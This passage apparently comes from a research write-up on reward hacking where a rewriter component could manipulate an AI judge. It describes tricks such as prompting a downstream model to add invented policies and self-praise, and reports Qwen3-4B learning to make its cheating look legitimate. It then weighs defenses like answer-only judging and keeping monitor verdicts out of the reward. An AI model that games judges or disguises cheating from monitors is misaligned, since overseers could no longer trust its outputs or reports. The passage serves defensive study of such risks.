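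Showing the judge only the final answer would block tricks like invented policies and self-praise, which a rewriter could otherwise ask the downstream model for in one sentence. This is practical when the answer is a number or a short expression, but not when it is an essay.

A judge that commits to its own answer first should work from the user's original question, without seeing the component's text. If it reads the rewritten question or the retrieved documents before committing, the component can influence its answer, and Zhou's ceiling no longer applies. For questions that require a search, the judge would need its own way to find documents. The method also doesn't suit open-ended requests, where two good answers may have little in common.

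Monitors can read the component's text as well as the final answer, which gives them an advantage. But penalizing suspicious text could train a rewriter to make the same instruction sound more innocent, as Qwen3-4B learned to make its cheating look legitimate. Developers can avoid creating that incentive by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward and using them only to choose which outputs people should check.
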